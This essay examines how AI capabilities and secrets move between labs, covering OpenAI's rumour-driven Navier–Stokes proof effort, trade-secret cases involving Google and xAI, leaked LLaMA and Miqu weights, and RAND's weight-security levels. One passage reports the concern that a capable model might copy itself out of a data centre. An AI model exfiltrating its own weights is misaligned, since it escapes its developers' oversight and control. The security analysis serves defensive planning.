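OpenAI gave each version of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents, copies of a model that work on a task and exchange messages. It also tried some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed the best ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents.

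They wrote about 130 billion tokens. Willison priced the whole effort of 300 billion tokens at $15 million, using OpenAI's public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Axios reported that OpenAI's figure is "millions of dollars".

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says it realised only "later" that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that it contacted them after its Lean check. Buckmaster says he wrote to OpenAI's mathematician two days before the agents had a proof, said he was probably the subject of the rumour, and got a reply the same day. Perhaps that mathematician had no contact with the people running the agents. But Buckmaster is known for his work on fluid equations, so from 3 September OpenAI could have guessed from his name alone which of the six problems to concentrate on. OpenAI attributes its choice of problem to its own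 success with Euler.

### Whether the pair's drafts helped OpenAI's model

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's programming tool Codex throughout their project. They and a co-author also used Codex and Anthropic's Claude to write most of the text of *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a paper on a simpler fluid equation. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its new model had seen their sessions. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), he has also said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

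OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. De-identifying a draft removes the author's name and leaves the mathematics intact. Popular AI notes that OpenAI may train on Codex sessions from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and excludes business accounts by default. The pair's drafts could therefore have entered the training data, depending on their accounts and settings.

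Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because of the choice of approach. He knew of almost nobody else working on the Clay problem using a smooth force, and he didn't think a model would arrive at that idea within days of being given the problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American.

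An innocent explanation for the similarity is that both groups drew on the same earlier work. The Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts. They built the flow from an infinite series of layers, but adding up the layers made the force rough. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to fix this. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and some agents had instructions to look for a blowup with a force. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also traces OpenAI's strategy to the pair's work.

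OpenAI's Euler proof is further evidence against copying. It covers the case without a force, which the pair had not solved, and Bubeck said it used totally different methods. The drafts may still have helped, and only an inspection of OpenAI's training data could rule that out.

### What the rumour was worth

A rumour of success can persuade a lab that an attempt is worth the money. If an attempt costs $5 million and success would be worth $50 million to the lab, trying makes sense only when the chance of success is above 10 percent. A lab that puts the chance at 2 percent won't try. If a rumour raises its estimate to 20 percent, it will try, even though it has learned no mathematics.

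This effect may have been small for OpenAI. Its new model was already doing unusually well on mathematical tests, and in June Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* had covered the competition to solve this problem. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." OpenAI might well have tried the model on them within a few weeks anyway.

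The rumour also made the attempt urgent, since a lab that expects someone else to publish first can't wait for its model to finish training. OpenAI started work four days into the training run and switched its agents to a newer version when one became available.

By OpenAI's account, the rumour contained nothing about the approach and didn't identify the right problem. Accurate news of the pair's work would have been much more useful, because it would have pointed to the route through a smooth force and, as with o1, saved a competitor from trying some of the alternatives. The Fields medallist Terence Tao read their papers when they came out and wrote on his blog, What's new, that it now looked "very feasible" to finish Navier–Stokes in the near future. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI, but how detailed it was isn't public.

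Buckmaster and Alpöge were going to publish within weeks, and any lab could then have started from their papers, so the rumour gained OpenAI a few weeks at most. A lead of that size can still decide who finishes first. The pair believed they already had a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, and might have gone on to solve the full problem themselves. Instead they rushed out papers they had meant to polish, one of which Buckmaster described as "AI slop".

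Tao had used Navier–Stokes as a cautionary example on 3 September, five days before the announcement. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his scenario, in which a company runs the whole search in private and solves the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics. After the announcement, he warned in a post that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem can trigger" a huge AI effort to finish it first (quoted in Wright, 2026, *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough Is a New Kind of Scientific Arms Race*). He feared that mathematicians would stop telling each other about promising ideas. Keeping quiet may not protect them, though, since word got out about Buckmaster and Alpöge even though they had announced nothing.

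### Why a proof is a special case

Proofs are unusually easy for a lab to reach when all it has is a rumour that a rival succeeded, because a failed attempt uses up only tokens, and other agents or a program like Lean can find the error quickly. A rumour that a rival has a better way to train models would leave the lab with much more to do, since it may need thousands of chips for weeks to find out whether a single method works.

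A result is also much easier to copy than the capability that produced it. Lei and Ren published their version of half of OpenAI's proof in the same month as the original, and they say they made no original mathematical contribution. They now understand the theorem as well as anyone, but understanding it doesn't give them a model that could prove another. OpenAI did not release its model, which the European Mathematical Society called a major problem for open science.

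OpenAI could act on the rumour because it already had such a model. The 88 hours show how quickly a leading lab can apply an existing capability to a new problem, but not how long a lab without such a model would need to build one.

### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is normal in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of it, 179 of which involved two discoverers. He attributed them to the knowledge that scientists share. He also thought multiple discovery was more common than the record suggests, because scientists who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the work. OpenAI, by contrast, started work after hearing that someone else had succeeded.

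Researchers working separately can share an AI model as well as a question. In July 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and two professors in California, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, submitted separate proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the main ideas. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk earlier that month and pursued it separately. Neither side needed to know that the other had succeeded, because both had the same question and the same model.

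The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, gave AI labs the same test at the same time. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. As with GPT-5.5 and Mythos, the gap was too short for a new training run, so Google must have had the ability already. Its systems had reached silver-medal standard the year before, and everyone in the field knew that gold was the next target.

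DeepSeek certainly knew of both results when it released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025. The release came 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, almost exactly the gap between o1-preview and R1. The model also solved five of the six problems, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had trained one model to grade proofs and used the grades as rewards for another that wrote them. Solutions had been public for months, so the score is weaker evidence than one earned during the contest, but DeepSeek had still reproduced a capability as well as a result.

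On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) related in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The statement is an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that no fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

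Both companies supplied Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours to find and 17 more to formalise, so OpenAI probably started before it saw Anthropic's release. The order of the two releases doesn't rule out that OpenAI heard a rumour several days earlier, as it had in September.

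## Secrets carried by employees: the Google and xAI cases

OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing only that someone had succeeded. A lab can learn far more by hiring a person who did the work, especially if that person brings documents. US courts have dealt with two prominent accusations of this kind. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. In the other case, a judge dismissed a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through former xAI employees. No evidence has emerged in either case that a competitor built anything with the information.

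### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets he took covered the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These secrets would have helped a company train models, but they didn't include a model.

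Ding pasted text and screenshots from internal pages into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, the government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages and said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

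The uploads began in May 2022, the month Ding first spoke by video to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. Rongshu soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. At an investors' event in Beijing that November, he presented a plan to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform for Chinese conditions.

Google was slow to notice. According to The Wire China, pasting the text removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software looked for. In early December 2023, security staff noticed 66 uploaded files. An investigator phoned Ding, who denied having another job, and closed the case after Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Ding was in China at the time, and an intern was swiping his badge at the office. He might well have got away if he had not promoted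 the technology on stage, but late that month someone outside Google told the company about his presentation. Google suspended his access within an hour, and the FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

### Whether Ding's company gained anything

Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone. Besides him, Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time. The start-up programme MiraclePlus took a 7 percent stake in Zhisuan, for which it normally paid $300,000. Earlier that year, a venture capital firm had turned down Ding and Rongshu's chairman because their pitch didn't explain the technical details well enough for the firm to judge whether the plan was feasible.

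Steve Novak, an expert witness for Ding's defence, testified that it was "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. An experienced team might still have learned something useful from them, even though they were not a complete blueprint. But Zhisuan had no such team and no supercomputer. Google did not sell its TPUs to other companies at the time, and the plan Ding had discussed at Rongshu relied on large numbers of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, which the US had restricted from export to China in autumn 2022.

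One company that considered hiring Ding doubted that his lawful experience at Google would be much use. It told his recruiter that Google had developed most of its infrastructure itself, so Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

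Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but acquitted Ding of espionage on 20 August. He objected mainly that Ding had finished copying the secrets by spring 2023, while the evidence that he hoped to work with state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer that December. At a hearing, Chhabria replied that "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" was not a new theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

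On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He also ordered two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The maximum was ten years for each theft count. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). By then the Justice Department was appealing the espionage acquittal, and Ding was appealing his conviction.

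### What counts as a trade secret, and as taking one

Prosecutors charged Ding under a 1996 criminal law. Companies can bring their own lawsuits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which uses the same definition of a trade secret. Information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents didn't meet this definition, but the jury found that all seven categories did. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm could not be a trade secret after DeepSeek published it, but unpublished details that made it work better could be.

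A company breaks the law if it acquires a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, someone obtained by improper means. It can also break the law by using or disclosing such a secret. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaking a duty of confidentiality, and persuading someone else to break one. The Act explicitly excludes from its definition of improper means both independent derivation and reverse engineering, or working out how a lawfully obtained product works. A contract may still forbid a customer to reverse-engineer a product.

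These exceptions keep trade secrets weaker than patents. An inventor who patents an invention has to publish it, but can stop others from using it for about 20 years, even if they came up with it independently. If a trade secret gave the same power, a company could hide its method and still forbid everyone else to discover it. The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), which allowed state trade secret law alongside federal patents. Trade secret law therefore gave OpenAI no claim against a rival that studied o1's published chains of thought and worked out a similar training method.

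Suppose an engineer moves from Lab A to Lab B, and three months later B releases a model trained with A's unpublished method. A has to prove that B took the method, but often has only indirect evidence, such as the similarity of the methods and the engineer's access to both. B can defend itself with dated code, experiment logs and messages showing that its team was already working towards the method. Records of failed attempts, such as DeepSeek's with tree search, are especially useful. The same records could hurt B's defence if they show that the team abandoned its old approach the week the engineer arrived.

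### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In August 2025, it sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied confidential files to his own devices after accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or other competitors. Such an order is meant to prevent harm while a case proceeds, and doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

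A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to get source code and other secrets. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not say that the recruiter had told them to.

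Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports that she found xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. She allowed xAI to revise its complaint but refused it a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she said xAI should have investigated properly before suing.

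The revised complaint focused on Li, and Lin dismissed it on 15 June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She also held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI can't refile the suit, but it could appeal the dismissal. Lin did not decide whether Li took files, which is the subject of a separate suit against him.

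The dismissal also didn't settle whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit this early generally assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they describe a violation of the law. xAI had not had the chance to question OpenAI's engineers under oath or search its code for copied work. A company may need its competitor's records to prove its case, but it can't get them until it has made a plausible accusation without them. The dismissal therefore shows that xAI's allegations were inadequate, but it is only weak evidence that OpenAI learned nothing.

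### What engineers may take with them

California law voids most non-compete agreements, so an engineer at a San Francisco lab can resign on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge also can't stop someone from taking a job, and can restrict the work only if there is evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows. Confidentiality agreements remain enforceable.

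In 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". This is partly true, because engineers may use their general skill anywhere, including the tacit knowledge they gain from training large models. But a specific secret is still a secret if someone memorises it instead of copying it. For example, an engineer who has learned to recognise an unstable training run may use that skill for a new employer, but may not disclose the unpublished data mix behind the old employer's next model.

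Trade secret law is hardest to apply to knowledge of what failed. A new hire who knows which methods don't work can save a lab months of testing. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says that proof that a process won't work can be a trade secret. But an engineer can't forget a failed experiment, and it would be absurd to make the new employer repeat it. The engineer may also pass on the lesson without mentioning the experiment, by suggesting a different method.

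Some labs outside California can delay departing employees from joining a rival. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had non-compete agreements of up to a year with some of its staff in Britain. A lab that pays a researcher not to work for a year presumably expects the researcher's knowledge to be worth much less by then.

### How fast methods spread this way

Researchers have little direct evidence of how employees spread AI secrets between companies, because people who share a method in conversation leave no record. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies in other industries for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that competitors generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. That information came from suppliers, patents and reverse engineering as well as from employees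 who changed jobs, so the figure doesn't measure the employees' contribution alone.

Anthropic's early history is a better example of people carrying a capability to a new company. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including Tom Brown and Ben Mann, the first two authors of the GPT-3 paper. By that December, Anthropic had described a language model with 52 billion parameters, a little under a third as many as GPT-3. Meta, a far larger company, didn't release its reproduction of GPT-3 until the following May. But Meta had also started late, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the founders' experience saved. OpenAI had published most of the method, and Anthropic's founders mainly brought the skill to use it.

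Hiring doesn't always spread a method quickly, since no competitor matched o1 during the ten months of rumours before its release. Perhaps few people at OpenAI knew the important details, or those who left kept them confidential. New employers may also have heard about the method and doubted it was worth trying.

The number of people who know a secret makes a large difference. Suppose that n people know it, and that each has a 1 percent chance of leaving for a competitor in any month. The chance that none of them has left after t months is

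0.99^(n × t)

The chance that everyone stays for six months is about 74 percent in a group of five and about 30 percent in a group of 20. The calculation treats each departure as independent, but colleagues often leave together, as xAI's eight former employees appear to have done. It also doesn't account for how many of those who leave would reveal the secret.

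## Leaked and stolen model weights

An engineer can remember a training method and take it to a new employer, but a large model has too many weights to memorise, so someone has to copy the file. Neither of the two best-known leaks, in 2023 and 2024, seems to have required breaking into the developer's computers.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The leaker was probably someone Meta had approved, or someone close to an approved person. Users were soon passing the files directly to one another, so Meta couldn't get them back.

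The models were good for their size. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. A week after the leak, a programmer published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

The leak gave the public these models only a few months early. On 18 July 2023, 137 days after the link appeared, Meta released Llama 2, a better model, for anyone to download. Excitement over the leaked models may have encouraged Meta to do this, in which case the leak also brought forward Llama 2's release.

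In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it thought it came close to GPT-4, then the best model available. Within days, Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, explained that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. Mistral had made that model by further training Meta's Llama 2, so Miqu also showed what a company can do with another company's weights.

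*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a top model leaking irreversibly, and cites press reports on both. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't hand out the weights of their best models, so someone would have to take them from the company or from a data centre that runs them.

### Suspicions and warnings

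The public evidence that anyone has stolen weights from one of these closed labs consists of suspicions and warnings. An August 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks cited a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to American labs' weights. This was a judgement about what Chinese spies could do, and the cited passage named no stolen model. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported on 1 October 2026 that direct theft of complete weights was still fairly rare, but its article, *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), gave no example.

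A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of never became public. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an ordinary software update that about 18,000 organisations installed. The hackers then targeted more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of undetected access.

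In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they would tell the government about a security threat. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) adds that the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had access to weights, and set a deadline of 20 May.

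Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the autumn. He asked for data on every known attempt by an adversary to obtain their weights and for details of their defences. He argued that US national security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies, according to 中财网, which mentions no replies.

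At an April hearing of the same committee, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood said, "We are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if China's Communist Party decides to steal them, according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. In July, former officials urged the intelligence agencies to do more to protect AI companies from spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

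In November, a joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction can mean distillation, so the finding doesn't imply anyone stole weights. The report also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the government knows more.

### RAND's five security levels

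For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. The study listed 38 ways to obtain or imitate a model's weights, including distillation, tricking an employee into revealing a password, bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Some of these methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

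RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres | Not specified |
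| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through restricted software | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no connection to the outside world, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

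The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how high a priority a state gives to stealing the weights. RAND's SL4 attackers can mount more than 100 such operations a year, so they don't give any single target their full attention. An SL5 attacker might assign the equivalent of 1,000 experts to one operation for years, on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". A lab has to keep its model online to sell access, and nobody knew how to use the products then on the market to protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

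Another weakness of SL2 is that it doesn't cover employees. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google show how much an insider can take. Strong defences in one area also don't make up for a gap in another. If a lab guards its main data centre well but gives a customer a copy of the weights, as Mistral did, their safety depends on the customer's security.

The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage. The largest K2-Horizon model fills 758 gigabytes. If a data centre's hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes per second, sending the whole file would take

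758,000,000 / 100 ≈ 7.6 million seconds ≈ 88 days

That would give the security team almost three months to notice. But in January 2026, researchers found that compressing the weights could let a thief move them out in days instead of months. They proposed defences such as watermarks for tracing a stolen copy. RAND's experts had already disagreed about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful, while others said they wouldn't work and would severely disrupt normal use.

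The experts agreed on most of what SL1 and SL2 require, but much less on the higher levels. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted labs to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

### How secure the labs are

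In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4, while some were well below the rest. She is well placed to judge, because she co-leads a task force of about 40 people trying to make SL5 possible for American labs. However, the estimate is now a year and a half old, and she stressed that it was her own and that no lab had published its level.

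On Anthropic's own scale, ASL-3 is a set of protections that includes security for weights. It isn't the same standard as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced these protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That month Anthropic called theft of its weights an unlikely way for someone to get sustained help in causing serious harm. Its policy has since become stricter. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now has to guard against insiders, and it names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

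Anthropic is still working to improve the security of its weights. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In its safety roadmap, Anthropic also aims for "major hardening" of its systems against theft by July 2027.

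None of this amounts to SL5. The first version of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026, and a lab would still have to build what it describes. Thiergart expects some of the usual government methods to fail because security clearances take too long, many of the labs' engineers aren't US citizens, and strict limits on who may know what would slow research too much. She also wants labs to treat their own models as possible insider threats, since a capable model might try to copy itself out of a data centre.

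### What a thief gets

A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, put that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These estimates cover computing but leave out most of the spending on staff and infrastructure.

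The thief also escapes the developer's control. A lab can watch what its customers ask and close their accounts, but it can't see what happens on a thief's computers. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can undo this with further training. A thief can also adapt the model to new tasks, much as Mistral adapted Llama 2, though Mistral had Meta's permission.

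A thief who takes the weights doesn't get the lab's training data or most of its algorithmic secrets, which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, aren't in any single file. The thief may also need details of the architecture that the weights don't fully reveal. When the lab finishes its next model, the thief has to break in again or do without it.

Running the model takes a lot of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the 758-gigabyte K2-Horizon model needs at least ten chips just to hold its weights. These chips usually come in servers of eight, which makes two servers, or 16 chips. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip per hour, one running copy would cost

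16 × $2 = $32 per hour

A criminal group could afford that, but a company that wanted to compete with the lab would need far more chips. If each copy could serve 200 people at once, serving a million at once would take 5,000 copies and 80,000 chips. A chip shortage therefore hinders a thief who wants to build a business on a stolen model much more than one who wants to misuse it.

### How much time a theft gains

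Mahmood told Congress that people generally consider China's best AI to be about seven months behind America's. Suppose a Chinese company would match a new American model seven months after its release, and steals the weights after one month. The theft gains it

7 − 1 = 6 months

If the company needs another month to get the stolen model running, it gains five months. If it steals the weights in month five, it gains two months, and if it steals them after month seven, it gains nothing.

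The company would gain more from a theft before release. Suppose the American lab finished the model three months before releasing it, and the thief took it the day it was finished. The company would then have the model ten months early, and for the first three of those months competitors couldn't distill it and might not know it existed.

How much a thief gains depends just as much on the size of the lead. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is 12 months, a rival that steals the weights after one month gains 11 months. An American lab three months behind another would gain only two months from the same theft, and would risk criminal charges and ruinous lawsuits.

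A stolen model also falls further behind the frontier over time. If the American lab improves steadily and the Chinese company would otherwise stay seven months behind, the company would match the model through its own work seven months after the model's release. Stealing it one month after release therefore moves the company closer to the frontier for only six months, unless the company can improve the stolen model faster than it would have improved its own.

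Hackers who stay inside the lab's network can do much better. If the lab releases a new model every three months and they copy each one a month later, the company is never more than four months behind, and its average lag is

(1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 months

The SolarWinds hackers' 14 months of access would have been long enough to copy at least four models at that pace. By preventing later thefts, discovering an intruder after the first theft can be worth more to the lab than the first model was.

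Nevo has said that stealing a model might put an attacker years further ahead than it would otherwise be. That is hard to reconcile with a lag of seven months if the attacker is a leading Chinese lab. It is plausible if the attacker is a country with no such lab, or if the labs that catch up keep their weights private.

### When a stolen model matters most

Many possible thieves, such as criminal gangs, could never train a frontier model. Without theft, a gang would have to wait until someone published equally good weights. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to eight months, depending on the test, so for many purposes a theft would save the gang no more time than it would save a Chinese lab. It would save more time where open models are weakest, as Kimi K3 was at writing the most dangerous exploits. If developers decide that a skill is too dangerous to publish,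 the gang can't simply wait, and a theft might save it years.

A few months can also be enough to do great harm. Nevo worries most about someone using a stolen model for "something terrible", and points out that the lab having an even better model by then wouldn't help. Hacking is the clearest example, because defenders use the time before attackers catch up to repair their software. Suppose defenders need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and attackers would have an equal model in month seven. The defenders would finish in time, but if attackers stole the model in month one, they would have five months in which some of the flaws were still open.

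Restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, delays the spread of a capability only if the weights stay secure. It also makes the weights a more attractive target, because an attacker can't get the same help by opening an account.

Stolen models that do AI research pose a different problem, because they can benefit a rival even after they are out of date. Suppose a stolen model makes a rival's research 1.5 times as fast for six months. The rival completes nine months' worth of research, three more than it would have done without the model, and keeps the results. Its researchers also learn how to build the next model.

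Labs may keep models of this kind to themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Those scores don't measure how much Model 2 would speed up the research of a rival that stole it, and the rival would have to divide its chips between running the model and testing its ideas. A company short of chips might get much less than the 1.5-fold speedup in the example.

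## What secrecy and security can protect: the arguments

A lab can guard its weights, its methods, or the fact that it has built something new. Each precaution costs money or slows the lab's work. Some people think these precautions achieve little because rivals catch up anyway. Others want labs to protect their methods the way governments protect weapon designs. A few cases suggest that a lab keeps its lead longest by showing nothing.

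### Whether a few months are worth protecting

One argument against expensive security is that rivals would reach any new capability within months even if they stole nothing, and that a few months make little difference, so a lab shouldn't slow its own work to prevent theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, rejects this argument in *lock down the labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He attributes a version of it to people who expect American labs to stay just ahead by being faster in other ways, even if their secrets leak. Hoogland's view that OpenAI effectively gave away the formula for o1 also supports the argument against expensive security.

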